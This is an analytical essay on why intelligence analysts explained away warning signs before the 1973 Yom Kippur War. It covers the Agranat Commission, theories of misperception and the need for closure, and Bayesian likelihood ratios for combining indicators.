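On 1 October Egypt began a large exercise, Tahrir 41. Egypt had held exercises near the canal in most years. According to the Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming*, Israelis feared an invasion each time, but none came. This exercise was larger. The CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1973) of 6 October described it as "more realistic" than usual because troops were moving and Egypt had mobilised more reservists. There were also reports that Egyptian soldiers had permission to break the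 Ramadan fast. However, much of Egypt's air force and navy seemed to be training normally, as did Syria's air force.

On 3 October, the Soviet Union started flying the families of its advisers out of Egypt. No exercise requires this, and it is the kind of step Grabo wanted analysts to look for. About a thousand people had left by the 5th. Soviet transport aircraft, including their heaviest type, were also flying to Damascus. Soviet ships left Port Said and Alexandria, according to *Declassified* (Gross, 2020), an article on documents newly released by the Israeli defence ministry.

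The CIA bulletin suggested that the Soviets might be leaving because they feared a war, or because they had fallen out with Egypt and were using the tension as an excuse to go without giving further offence. The second explanation had some precedent, since Sadat had sent thousands of Soviet military personnel home the year before. But it did not explain the flights from Syria, unless Moscow had fallen out with Syria at the same time.

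Zeira told a meeting on 5 October that he found "the Soviet thing" the most problematic and serious of the signs, but still did not see the Egyptians and Syrians attacking. Ynet, an Israeli news site, quotes him that day as rating the likelihood of war "low and even lower than low". He then added that there were more question marks than 24 hours earlier.

In a written estimate that day, his research department listed a long series of warning signs and acknowledged in paragraph 40 that the deployment on the canal looked like preparation for an offensive. It still concluded that war was unlikely, because it believed Egypt had not changed its view of the balance of forces. None of the listed signs was evidence about Egypt's view of that balance, so more signs of the same kind could not have overturned the conclusion.

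By then, five of the six senior analysts who covered Egypt and Syria thought war certain or highly likely, but nobody who received the estimate was told. The intelligence staffs of the navy and of Northern Command, which faced Syria, had also read the movements as preparation for war, and their views did not reach Zeira's superiors either. But Ephraim Lapid, then deputy head of the branch's collection department, recalled to Israel Hayom that in meetings under Brigadier General Aryeh Shalev, the head of research, participants were asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody raised a hand.

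At 4:45 that afternoon, Military Intelligence received a four-sentence message marked urgent. According to the message, Syria was expelling the Soviet experts, their families were leaving too, and the Syrians had explained that this was because Egypt and Syria intended to go to war against Israel. If the source was right, this explained the evacuation that had puzzled everyone. But Meir and the chief of staff, Lieutenant General David Elazar, did not see a report based on the message until 6:35 the next morning.

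Shalev later wrote to the Agranat Commission that an officer had read the message to Zeira word for word and that Zeira had ordered the delay. Zeira replied that he did not remember doing so, but that the message may not have seemed to add anything to the existing assessment and he may have hoped for something more significant soon. He had some grounds for caution, because the sources were repeating what the Syrians had told the Soviets. But it was the first report to give a reason for the evacuation, and the reason was war, so Zeira could find nothing new in it only if he had already decided that such reports were wrong.

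The table sets out the main signs with the explanation that analysts gave for each.

| Sign | Harmless explanation | Could the exercise account for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of a Syrian plan to take the Golan, spring to 2 October | A general plan that the army practised all year; Syria was too weak to carry it out alone | Partly. Armies do train on real plans, but one source said the training was a disguise |
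| Syrian build-up on the Golan | Defence against another Israeli strike, or a show of strength after the air battle | No. The exercise was Egyptian |
| Egyptian build-up on the canal, from late September | The usual autumn exercise | Largely, though it was on an unprecedented scale |
| More Egyptian reservists called up | A more realistic exercise than usual | Yes |
| Evacuation of Soviet families from Egypt and Syria, 3–5 October | A quarrel between Moscow and Cairo | No |
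| Departure of Soviet ships from Egyptian ports | The same quarrel | No |
| Return of Sukhoi bombers to an airfield north of Damascus | None; the Israelis told the Americans they could not explain it | No |
| Message of 5 October giving war as the reason for the evacuation | Nothing new; better information might follow | No |

Analysts explained away the evidence by giving each alarming sign its own harmless explanation, so the signs never accumulated into a warning. Several of the explanations were plausible, and a CIA historian still calls the exercise explanation a reasonable reading of the facts. But they could all be true only if, in the same week, Egypt was holding an unusually large exercise, Syria feared an Israeli raid, and Moscow fell out with its allies, whereas a joint attack explained every sign in the table.

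The estimate finally changed because of Marwan. On the night of 5 October he met Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, in London and told him that war would begin the next day. Meir's military secretary telephoned her with Zamir's warning at 3:50 in the morning, according to Tsoref's study of her leadership. The Israelis expected the attack at about six in the evening, but it came four hours earlier, while the army was still calling up reserves and moving tanks towards the canal.

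### The "special means"

Zeira told the Agranat Commission that he had asked himself what his insurance was if his analysts were wrong, and that he had counted on certain sources with excellent access to show whether the conception still held. He was referring to the listening devices, which the Israelis called the "special means of collection".

Most details of the devices remain secret. The American writer Howard Blum, quoted in Israel Hayom, describes them as battery-powered and attached to telephone and cable lines buried in the sand outside Cairo. Israeli operators switched them on by remote signal and could then hear calls on the lines and conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood. The batteries did not last long, and replacing them would have meant sending commandos into Egypt. Israel also risked the Egyptians finding the devices or using them to feed it false information.

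In the summer of 1973 the Egyptians found some Israeli equipment. Israel Hayom reports that it was not directly linked to the special means, while Bar-Joseph writes in The Wilson Quarterly that the Egyptians got hold of one of the devices. From June, the Israelis switched the devices on only for a few hours every few weeks, to check that they worked. Only Zeira could authorise further use. When Tahrir 41 began, the head of collection and the commander of the listening unit asked him to do so. According to Bar-Joseph, he refused because he was afraid of losing the devices and was sure there would be no war.

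Zeira's superiors did not know this. On the morning of 5 October the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked him whether there was anything unusual in the chatter on the Egyptian lines. Zeira answered, "Totally quiet." Elazar testified that he learned only after the war that the devices had been off. Two of Zeira's subordinates later recalled Elazar telling them that he had asked Zeira, who assured him all the sources were in use. Israel Galili, a minister close to Meir, told the commission he had been completely certain that the devices were working. Asked why he had not consulted anyone, Zeira said it was not in his nature to pass decisions within his own authority up to his superiors.

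Zeira disputes part of this story. He told Israel Hayom in 2013 that he had a document from the operator showing that the system ran for more than nine hours, from Thursday night until 11 on Friday morning, and picked up nothing of value. The historian Yigal Kipnis agrees that the system was used to listen, and cites a telegram from that Friday afternoon that lists the lines covered and the insignificant results. Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the unit that operated the devices, insists that it was a technical check and had ended at least three hours before Zeira answered Dayan. Lapid said forty years later that he still did not know who was right.

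Even on Zeira's version, the silence was much weaker evidence than Dayan and Elazar supposed. They thought the devices had been on all week, but they had been on for one night at most. It is also unclear what a full week of listening would have produced. Kipnis argues that the Egyptians expected the Israelis to be listening and delivered by hand, in paper envelopes, the order to turn the exercise into an attack. Uri Naaman, then a young lieutenant in Military Intelligence, remembers that the devices confirmed preparations for war once they were fully on, hours before the attack. Noam Shapira, a more senior signals officer, thinks the Israelis would have learned nothing new from them.

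Dayan and Elazar took the devices' silence as evidence against an attack because they assumed the devices were on and would pick up preparations for one. The reasoning had also become circular. Zeira left the devices off partly because he thought war was unlikely, and his superiors believed him partly because they thought the devices were on. Bar-Joseph argues in *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013) that this misunderstanding is the missing explanation for why Israel failed to call up the reserves despite having so much information. Its leaders would have been willing to wait, even after so many warnings, because they expected a better one.

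### Why American agreement added little

American intelligence reached the same conclusion as the Israelis. On 4 October its agencies wrote that major hostilities remained unlikely for the immediate future. In its bulletin of 6 October, the CIA judged that neither side seemed "bent on initiating hostilities" and that a military adventure would be suicidal for Assad. The agreement between the two countries' intelligence services was not good evidence that they were right, because the Americans had relied heavily on the Israelis.

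On the morning of the attack, the American ambassador, Kenneth Keating, told Meir how Israeli answers had reassured Washington. The first reports had alarmed the Americans, and they had questioned the Israelis. The Israelis replied that the Egyptian deployment on the canal looked threatening but was defensive, and they gave a similar answer about Syria. They said they knew of the Soviet flights but were not clear about their purpose. Ray Cline, the State Department's intelligence chief, was blunter in a document published by the National Security Archive: "we were brainwashed by the Israelis, who brainwashed themselves."

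According to the CIA's history, American analysts deferred to the Israelis because they assumed that Israel would know of any major attack on its own territory and would ask for help if it expected one. They also found it hard to contradict the Israelis about Israel's own security. The history lists other causes too, including a reorganisation of the CIA's estimates and the recent departure of several of its best Middle East analysts.

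The Americans had evidence of their own, including the September reports on the Syrian plan. A US post-mortem in December 1973 described the intelligence as "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate", and the conclusions drawn from it as "starkly" wrong. So the Americans depended on the Israelis mainly for interpretation. Their early alarm was more independent than their later view, and if they had held to it after talking with Israel, Meir would have had a real second opinion. Instead, Washington largely repeated the view of her own Military Intelligence.

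### What the Agranat Commission found

Meir at first told the public that any inquiry would be orderly and that "heads would not roll", according to the Israel State Archives' *Introduction* to its papers on the commission. Public pressure forced her government to appoint the five-member Agranat Commission in November 1973. Its interim report appeared in April 1974.

The commission attributed the intelligence failure to three things. First, Military Intelligence clung to the conception after it had, in practice, become obsolete. Second, Zeira assured the army that he would give warning of an all-out war in time for an orderly call-up, and the army built its defence plans on this promise, though he had no grounds for making it so absolute. Third, his analysts received many warning reports in the last days and misread them. They explained an unprecedented deployment as defence in Syria and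 an exercise in Egypt. The commission also thought that Zeira had been too cautious in using the extra means of collection he had, and that it was dangerous for the government to hear only one organisation's assessment. Israel later gave other agencies their own analysts.

It also criticised the army for having no detailed plan for the regular forces to hold both fronts alone against a surprise attack. It thought Elazar should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of the week and an extensive one by Friday morning, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

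The commission recommended removing Zeira, Shalev, Elazar and other officers. It cleared Dayan, finding that a reasonable defence minister was not obliged to order more than his generals had advised. It praised Meir for approving full mobilisation on Saturday morning.

Zeira accepted that he shared responsibility for misjudging the enemy's intentions, but he rejected two of the findings. He insisted that in April 1973 he had promised Meir only to warn of preparations for war, not of intentions. He also argued that judging what foreign leaders intend was a job for the prime minister and her ministers at least as much as for army officers. He had a case on the first point, since his branch had reported the preparations in detail, but it had also repeatedly told the government that they did not mean war.

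### Did the politicians' choices matter more?

Critics attacked the commission's verdict at once. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency ran a report titled *Behind the Headlines Agranat Report Seen as Whitewash of the Political Establishment*. The public was angry at political leaders as well as the generals, and Meir resigned ten days after the interim report came out. Revisionist historians and journalists have since argued that the politicians were the main cause of the disaster.

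Meir had heard Hussein's warning in person. Oren argues that about 36 hours before the war, Dayan and Elazar, and later that day Meir, set aside the estimate that war was unlikely and began to work on the assumption that it might come. They put the regular forces on alert and asked the United States to calm the Arabs and the Soviets, but did not call up the reserves. In Oren's view, they knew war was possible but believed the regular army would hold the line whatever happened, so even the worst case would not be very bad. Oren calls this belief the real conception of 1973.

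The revisionists also point to politics. An election was due at the end of October, and mobilisation might have alarmed voters or looked like a provocation. Kipnis told Israel Hayom that Dayan believed Sadat would not attack before giving a secret diplomatic process a chance, and that this belief guided decisions more than anything Military Intelligence said. Kipnis (2023) argues that the war did not surprise the Israeli leadership at all. He quotes Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, telling Meir afterwards that the war could have been prevented during 1973. Oren adds that the commission was hardly neutral, since one of its members, the former chief of staff Yigael Yadin, had asked Meir's confidants hours before joining whether she would give him a cabinet post.

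Some of this is persuasive. The commission did apply different standards to Elazar and Dayan. It said Elazar should have sought mobilisation even without knowing the enemy's intentions, but it excused Dayan for following the advice he was given. Yet Elazar had also relied on Zeira, and had apparently been misled about the devices. The belief that the regulars would hold was a serious mistake in its own right, and it made a low probability of war seem safer than it was.

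But the claim that the leaders were not surprised is too strong. On Friday they thought war was possible, which is different from expecting it the next day. They also delayed mobilising at least partly because they trusted Zeira's promise of warning and believed that the special means were on. The best evidence against the revisionists is that Meir approved full mobilisation on Saturday morning, within hours of Marwan's warning, although the election was still ahead and the diplomatic drawbacks were unchanged. She refused a pre-emptive strike, however, so politics still shaped her response. Tikvah's *No Surprise* (2023), a fiftieth-anniversary article, also rejects the view that surprise did not matter in the end.

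The conception explains why so many signs of an attack produced an estimate of "low probability". Kissinger's remark concerns a different question. A more flexible Israeli position on Sinai might have prevented the war, but the lack of one does not explain the estimate. The leaders' faith in the regular army explains why they thought they could accept the estimate even after they had begun to doubt it. A firm warning on Friday would probably have brought the reserves out a day earlier. Even without one, a less confident government might have called them up, and Elazar could have urged this on the evidence he had.

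## Why do able analysts explain away the signs that do not fit?

The Israelis who dismissed the build-up of October 1973 knew their subject, and so did the American officers who lost track of the Japanese carriers in 1941. Writers on warning have therefore looked for causes other than incompetence. They point to how analysts argue, the effect of expectations on what people notice, a personal dislike of open questions, and the incentives inside intelligence agencies. Several of these causes can operate at once, but they would lead to somewhat different mistakes, so the cases help somewhat in telling them apart.

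### The search for "other explanations"

Grabo watched colleagues explain signs away for most of her career, and in *Anticipating Surprise* she describes it as a technique. When there are too many alarming facts to ignore, a sceptic offers a harmless reason for each one, however implausible. Roundups, which are reports that gather indications from many sources, are especially vulnerable because some of their items are always uncertain. The sceptic can cast doubt on the items one by one without having to show that no attack is coming. Grabo thinks that anyone who searches hard enough can find an innocent reading for nearly any indication, and she warns against letting the most reluctant people "destroy the fabric of indications thread by thread".

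Explaining away signs one at a time can mislead analysts even when each explanation is probably right. Suppose a roundup has five items, and the harmless explanation of each has a four-in-five chance of being right. A reader who takes the items singly will accept all five explanations. But if the explanations are independent, the chance that all five are right is only about one in three. At least one is probably wrong, though that would not by itself mean war. All five are more likely to be right if the explanations are connected. For example, one exercise can account for troops, reservists and ammunition, so the sceptic needs one assumption instead of three. Grabo's complaint is therefore strongest in a case like Israel's, where analysts needed several unconnected explanations at once.

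Her evidence is her own experience. She says that roundups "very often" proved good guides to coming action, even when some details were wrong, but she does not count how many did or how many were followed by no action. Harmless explanations are also usually true, and an analyst who never looked for one would report every exercise as an invasion. Looking for them becomes a fault when analysts do it only for alarming signs. In 1941 Layton had a harmless explanation for the carriers' silence and did not give Kimmel the alarming one.

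### How expectations shape what people see

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who later consulted for the CIA, argued that people mostly do not notice when they search in only one direction. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) proposed that decision-makers tend to fit new information into the beliefs they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous and when they are confident in those beliefs.

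Part of his evidence came from a psychology experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed playing cards to subjects. Some cards had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red spade. Subjects needed a longer look to identify these cards than normal ones, and at first they sometimes took them for normal cards. Once they had partly confirmed a first guess, hardly anything could change their minds. But subjects who had correctly identified one trick card recognised others much more quickly. Similarly, an analyst who has never seen an adversary use a military exercise to hide preparations for war may need a great deal of evidence to recognise the first case.

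Jervis suggested that people hold on to their views more easily when contradictory information comes bit by bit than when it comes all at once, because each small conflict can pass unnoticed or require only a small exception. Intelligence agencies normally report this way. Grabo complains that they value the latest information too highly and lose sight of what the adversary has done over weeks and months. Preparations often seem to pause shortly before an attack, so a reader who sees only the latest report may conclude that the adversary has called off the attack.

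Jervis insisted that none of this makes the analysts irrational. People need some theory to interpret facts at all, and no theory accounts for every fact. Scientists explain away odd results every day. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande found that a star had apparently moved between two observations. He crossed out the first, put a question mark beside the second, and so missed a chance to discover Neptune. But an astronomer who gave up his theories at every strange reading would get nowhere, since most strange readings are mistakes. Intelligence analysts have even more reason to hold on to a view, because the other side may be trying to deceive them.

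A wrong estimate does not prove bad reasoning. Jervis notes that Winston Churchill fitted the evidence to his beliefs, as Neville Chamberlain did, rather than considering with an open mind whether the appeasers' explanation fitted each Nazi action better than his own. Churchill's beliefs happened to be right. Jervis's later book *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) quotes Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's board of estimates, admitting that he and his colleagues missed the Soviet decision to put missiles into Cuba because they could not believe that Khrushchev would make such a mistake. That was a sensible belief about a cautious adversary, but it led them to the wrong answer.

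Jervis gives no single rule for when holding on to a belief stops being reasonable, but the safeguards he recommends imply some tests. One is whether people are counting the same belief twice. If an event seems to confirm a view only because people interpreted it in the light of that view, it adds much less support than they think. The quiet end of the May 1973 alert gave the conception this weak kind of support.

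Another test is whether anyone has said in advance what evidence would count against the belief. In his 2010 book on the CIA's failure to see that the Shah of Iran was in danger and its misjudgement of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war, Jervis found that analysts often relied on beliefs that no evidence could refute. They also did not ask what they should expect to see if they were right. The Israelis could test the conception by watching for new weapons, but nobody had said what would show that Sadat had decided to fight without them. By the time the Soviet families left, the analysts were defending the conception more than using it to interpret the evidence.

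Jervis also distrusts opinions that all point the same way without a logical reason. In the winter of 1939, Finns who thought it disastrous to grant the Soviet Union a military base also tended to think the Soviets would back down if Finland refused. The two questions are nearly separate, but answering both in the convenient direction avoids a painful choice. Israeli leaders in 1973 similarly thought that war was unlikely, that the regular army could hold if war came, and that mobilising would be costly. Any of the three views might have been right, but each made it easier not to call up the reserves.

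This account is weak because it fits true beliefs as well as false ones. If Churchill and Chamberlain reasoned in the same way, expectations can explain why a belief survived but not why it was false. The experiments also tested individuals looking at cards, and Jervis himself warned that psychological findings apply to organisations only with great care. Expectations alone also cannot explain why Zeira and Shalev held to the conception in October 1973, when most of their senior analysts on Egypt and Syria had come to think war was likely.

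### The need for closure

One possible reason, from social psychology, is the need for closure, which Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, define as a desire for definite knowledge on an issue. In their theory, people with a strong need for closure want an answer as soon as possible, so they seize on early evidence. They then want to keep that answer, so they freeze, and later evidence makes little difference. Some people have a stronger need for closure as a lasting trait, but circumstances can also produce it in anyone.

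Jervis played down motives in 1968. He thought that expectations caused much of what looked like wishful thinking, and that they usually prevailed when they conflicted with wishes. The theory of closure makes a motive central again, but this motive is the wish for a firm answer, whether or not it is pleasant. A person with a strong need for closure could freeze on "war is coming" as easily as on "war is unlikely".

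Uri Bar-Joseph, the Israeli scholar who also wrote about the listening devices, applied the idea to 1973 with Arie Kruglanski, one of the psychologists who developed it. In *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure* (2003), they used newly available evidence about the days before the war and concluded that leading figures in Israeli intelligence had a high need for closure. This may have led those figures to freeze on the accepted view that an attack was unlikely, so further warnings did not change their minds.

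The explanation can account for disagreement among people who had the same files and held the same conception, because their temperaments may have differed. It also fits Zeira's reported refusal to switch on the devices, since someone who wants to keep a question closed might well avoid new evidence, though he also had a practical reason to refuse.

The study is a historical reconstruction. Nobody measured the officers' need for closure before the war, so the researchers had to infer it from how the officers behaved, already knowing which of them had been wrong. This risks circular reasoning, because an officer's refusal to change his mind can become the evidence for the trait that is supposed to explain the refusal. Zeira was just as firm in May, when he was right, and his firmness then looked like good judgement. The theory can also fit almost any pattern of behaviour, because the need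 for closure can come from either character or circumstances. If the strain of the crisis produced that need, it should also have affected the analysts who expected war, since they were under the same strain.

Jervis argues more generally that someone who studies only failures cannot tell whether a supposed cause was also present in the successes. He adds that comparisons within a single case can still make a causal claim plausible. The split among the Israeli analysts offers such a comparison, but to use it, a researcher would need to show that the dissenters had a lower need for closure, using evidence other than their dissent.

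Psychologists also disagree about how to measure the need for closure in people they can test. Neuberg, Judice and West argued in 1997 that the standard questionnaire did not separate it from a liking for structure, and that it measured several things at once, so its total score meant little. In reply, *Psychological theory testing versus psychometric nay saying* defends the questionnaire, arguing that the two concepts are the same and that a total score can be useful even if it measures more than one thing. Strojny, Kossowska and Strojny (2016) list doubts about whether motivation comes first in the way people form beliefs. The dispute does not refute the account of 1973, but it is a reason not to diagnose dead or retired generals with much confidence. The need for closure is best treated as a plausible description of how Zeira and his senior staff behaved, not yet as an explanation that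 has passed a test.

### What agencies reward and punish

Even an analyst who has reached the alarming conclusion may not put it in writing. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, Grabo asked a supervisor she respected why US intelligence had never judged an invasion even probable, despite so much evidence. He blamed the fear of being wrong, and she agreed. She had seen people soften their private views considerably when they had to write a formal opinion. They made their estimates impossible to prove wrong by adding a few "possibly"s, describing what the adversary could do but not what he intended, or suggesting that he had not yet decided.

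Grabo thinks the penalties for error encourage analysts to explain away such signs. If an analyst predicts an attack and none comes, everyone can see the mistake. If he fails to predict one that does come, he can say that the evidence was insufficient, and his career will probably not suffer. This seems true of Czechoslovakia, where the invasion did little direct harm to the United States. It is less true when the attack falls on the analyst's own country. The Agranat Commission recommended removing Zeira and Shalev for this kind of failure. But such punishments come after the disaster, while the penalty for a needless alarm comes within days.

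Caution also increases with rank. A junior analyst can conclude that an attack is coming without having to do anything about it, but the person who must wake a minister has more to lose. The more drastic the response, the more proof the minister will want. Grabo also describes how officials and analysts misunderstand each other. Many officials believe that intelligence agencies exaggerate to cover themselves or to seem useful, so they discount what they hear. Analysts, meanwhile, regard calm as professional and choose mild words. The official therefore discounts a warning that the analyst has already softened, and may not realise that it was a warning at all.

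She thinks analysts also hold back when they expect or want no action. She says the weak warnings about Korea in the spring of 1950 were "almost certainly" due in part to a belief that the United States would not respond to an invasion. In 1968, a Western military alert might have made matters worse, and she thinks this contributed to the reluctance to predict an invasion. These are inferences about other people's motives. A simpler explanation for the weak warnings about Korea is that the Americans also had very little information about the North.

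Earlier false alarms make this worse. Analysts can be right that an attack is coming but wrong about the date, and officials who have prepared once for nothing will have relaxed by the time it comes. Successful reassurance can have the same effect, and Zeira's had succeeded in May 1973. In his 1976 book on misperception, Jervis warned that "nothing fails like success". According to *Book Review* on The Cove, an Australian Army website, he meant that leaders apply whatever worked last time to later situations that it does not suit. Officials are right, to some extent, to trust a source less after it has been wrong, but they first need to know why nothing happened, since their own preparations may have deterred the adversary.

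The incentives explain some cases much better than others. People who fear being wrong write vague estimates, and American estimates in 1968 were vague. Zeira's estimates were definite, and overconfidence is a better explanation for them. Fear may still explain why the analysts below him who disagreed stayed silent.

Agencies can also err towards alarm, as American analysts did when they overestimated the threat before the Iraq war. Jervis argues against the common view that political pressure caused the overestimate. He thinks the analysts made real errors, but that their inferences were not unreasonable and sometimes made more sense of the evidence than the conclusions that turned out to be true. In his view, better work on Iran and Iraq would have made the estimates less certain but not fundamentally different.

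Readers of intelligence estimates do not welcome less certainty. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*, which presents Jervis's views, explains that presidents want clear answers because they must persuade the public and because they sleep more easily when one policy looks plainly better than the rest. Readers therefore have reasons to wait for a clear judgement, even though analysts have reasons to blur theirs.

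### Waiting for an unambiguous sign

Some writers consider this waiting the central mistake. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, begins with a planning session in which American officers argued for more than ninety minutes over how to define "unambiguous warning" and ended further apart than when they started. In the traditional scheme, strategic warning gives way to ambiguous warning as military preparations appear, and then to unambiguous warning in the last days before a war. Copple, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, thinks many people in the US Defense Department now assume that the final stage will always arrive in time. Copple urges them to plan on ambiguous warning and to base decisions on the adversary's posture and readiness for war.

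Before the Yom Kippur War, Israel's plans assumed about 48 hours of clear notice to call up the reserves. Egypt therefore needed only to create enough doubt to use up those hours, not to hide its army. It did so partly through years of exercises near the canal. Shortly before the attack, it also announced that it had released 20,000 of the reservists it had called up. The announcement was effective because it exploited the Israelis' need for certainty. It could not show that there would be no attack, but it could make waiting one more day seem reasonable.

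Pearl Harbor, Copple's other main case, fits less well. Copple argues that Kimmel and Short had ample warning and waited for a clearer one. But both commanders already expected war, and Short did act, though only against sabotage. A rule requiring them to act on ambiguous signs would not have specified which action to take.

Other examples in the article suggest that leaders sometimes miss even clear warnings. American and British intelligence warned of the Russian invasion of Ukraine three months ahead, and satellite pictures showed field hospitals near the border in the last days. The German and French governments were still caught off guard because they did not believe that Putin was serious. Copple also cites Borer, Twining and Burkett's finding that US intelligence gave unambiguous warning of the Tet Offensive in Vietnam, the Korean War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but leaders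 committed to other policies did not recognise it. The Korean example is doubtful if it refers to the North's attack in June 1950, which by Grabo's account American intelligence did not anticipate. If the other examples are right, those leaders had clear warnings and did nothing, which is a different fault from waiting for a clear warning. Copple is still right on the narrower point that "unambiguous" describes how a reader interprets the evidence as well as the evidence itself.

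No count supports the claim that there have been "dozens" of failures for every success like Ukraine. Both detailed cases are famous failures, so Jervis's objection applies here too. They cannot show how often governments have been right to wait for a clearer sign.

The article also does not discuss the drawbacks of acting early. Israel could have mobilised on ambiguous warning in October 1973, but the same rule might have emptied its offices and factories during other ambiguous Egyptian exercises. Egypt could then have exhausted Israel without fighting. Grabo reports that most warning professionals would accept several mistaken alerts to avoid missing one attack. The acceptable number depends on how much disruption an alert causes, and calling up an army of reservists is far more disruptive than telling pilots to stay near their aircraft.

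Copple's argument is strongest as advice about plans. A plan that works only if the government is certain in time is bad, and the government can improve it without treating every doubtful sign as an attack. It can shorten the time it needs to mobilise, or prepare modest steps it is willing to take on weak evidence. Israel could have drawn up, with little effort, a plan for its regular forces to hold both fronts alone, which the Agranat Commission found missing.

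## How should signs that disagree be weighed together?

Analysts who cannot wait for a clear sign have to combine several unclear ones. They can do this with Bayes' rule, which Thomas Bayes formulated in the eighteenth century. In the 1960s and 1970s, the CIA and the US Air Force paid for research into whether the rule could improve warning. Analysts who use it still have to judge the evidence themselves, but they must state exactly where they disagree.

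### The likelihood ratio

For each sign, the analyst estimates how probable it would be if an attack were coming and how probable it would be if not. The likelihood ratio is the first estimate divided by the second. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* gives the example of foreign troops deploying to a border. If the analyst thinks this is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the ratio is 2. A sign with a ratio of 1 is no help, however alarming it looks, and a ratio below 1 counts against an attack.

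Bayes' rule is simplest in the form of odds, which set the chance that something is true against the chance that it is not:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new sign arrived. The revised odds then become the prior odds for the next sign.

In an invented case, an analyst thinks there is a 5 percent chance (odds of 1 to 19) that a neighbouring country will attack this month. Then troops move towards the border, the army calls up reservists, bridging equipment goes forward and military radio traffic increases. A large exercise would produce all four signs, and the analyst gives each a ratio of 3. Finally, the families of the neighbour's foreign advisers start flying home. An exercise would not cause that, so the analyst gives this sign a ratio of 10.

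| How the analyst counts the signs | Combined ratio | Odds of attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signs yet | 1 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One of the four exercise signs alone | 3 | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| The families' departure alone | 10 | 10 to 19 | 34% |
| All five, as if independent | 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 10 = 810 | 810 to 19 | 98% |
| The four exercise signs as one, plus the departure | 3 × 10 = 30 | 30 to 19 | 61% |

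Analysts who judge each report separately against the original 5 percent, without carrying the result forward to the next, never get above 34 percent. They can dismiss all five signs without misjudging any one of them. Analysts who multiply all five together as if they were independent reach near certainty, which is also wrong because the first four are not.

Suppose the neighbour holds a large exercise in one peaceful autumn out of three, and that all four signs appear with every exercise and would also appear before an attack. Each sign is then three times as likely before an attack as in peacetime. Seeing all four is also only three times as likely, because in peacetime they appear together or not at all, so the other three add no evidence once the first has appeared.

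Real exercises are less regular, so the right answer often lies in between. If the neighbour exercised in half of all peaceful autumns, and each exercise had a two-in-three chance of showing each sign, each sign would still have a ratio of 3, but the four together would have a ratio of about 10, and the final probability would be 84 percent. If the analyst already knew that an exercise was under way, and that it would have taken place whether or not an attack was coming, the four signs would not change her estimate of 34 percent.

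The starting probability also matters. If the four signs are counted as one, an analyst who began at 1 percent would end at 23 percent, and one who began at 20 percent would end at 88 percent.

### When signs count separately

The alarmed analyst at 98 percent and the moderate one at 61 percent agree about the prior and every sign, but disagree about whether the signs are independent. That depends on how the neighbour's army behaves in peacetime, which analysts may be able to learn from records of past exercises.

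Signs can be connected without causing this problem. In *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (1966), a report for the Air Force, the University of Michigan psychologist Ward Edwards imagined that Russia cancelled all army leave and called its diplomats home from the United States. The two events would probably occur together, because a decision for war would cause both. Analysts can still multiply their ratios if the possibility of war is the only thing that connects them, but not if something else does, like the exercise in the invented case.

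A connection can also make two signs stronger together than apart. Edwards gives the example of a left-handed murder suspect and a fatal blow that came from behind and to the left. Each fact means little alone, but together they are significant. So analysts should ask how likely the whole combination would be if no attack were coming, rather than automatically discount connected signs.

A similar mistake is to count several reports of one event as several signs. In a 1967 CIA trial described in *A Theorem for Prediction*, Zlotnick counted events rather than reports, because otherwise a widely reported event would outweigh a more important one that few people saw. Successive photographs of the same missile site counted once, as did repeated broadcasts on one propaganda theme. More reports could make the analyst surer that the event had happened, but they did not make it stronger evidence of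 war.

### How rare is the sign in peacetime?

Grabo never used the mathematics, but her advice about rare signs concerns the same quantity. She wanted analysts to ask how often a step had occurred in peacetime, including during crises that ended without fighting, and how likely it was except in preparation for war. The answer corresponds to the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which limits how high the ratio can be. A step that occurs in half of all peaceful autumns can have a ratio of at most 2, even if every attacker takes it, while a step that occurs in one peaceful autumn in fifty can have a ratio as high as 50.

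A few rare signs can outweigh many common ones, because a sign's weight depends on how much more often it appears before an attack than at other times. In 1973, Egypt's exercises near the canal were familiar, but an exercise would not have caused the evacuation of Soviet families. A rare sign may still carry little weight if attackers almost never produce it either. Grabo's examples, such as full national mobilisation, avoid this problem because attackers commonly need to take those steps.

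Her distinction between a negative indication and a lack of information can also be expressed in numbers. Suppose the neighbour issues live ammunition before nine attacks in ten and in half of all peaceful autumns. If observers can see every depot and find that the army has issued none, the ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.5, or one-fifth, which would cut the 61 percent in the table to 24 percent. But if observers would notice ammunition being issued only one time in ten, the ratio for hearing nothing is about 0.96, and the probability falls only to 60 percent.

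Some evidence does not fit this scheme easily. In 1962 President Kennedy warned several times that the United States would take a grave view of strategic missiles in Cuba. He hoped the warnings would stop Moscow from sending any, so they could affect the Soviet decision as well as reflect it. Zlotnick points out that a mechanical analyst would still treat them as a sign that missiles were coming, since Kennedy was more likely to give them in that case. He asks the analyst to judge their effect on the odds directly instead. Evidence also weakens with age. A government's assurance in July is weaker evidence of its policy in September, because it may have changed its mind.

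### What a harmless explanation costs

Zlotnick also describes how an analyst can explain signs away while following the rule. "No invasion" covers several possibilities, such as continued calm and a bluff to frighten a small neighbour. After weeks of threats and military alerts, calm is no longer believable, so anyone who still expects no invasion must think the big power is bluffing. A bluffer would also send troops to the border, so the troop movement has a ratio of about 1 and hardly changes the odds.

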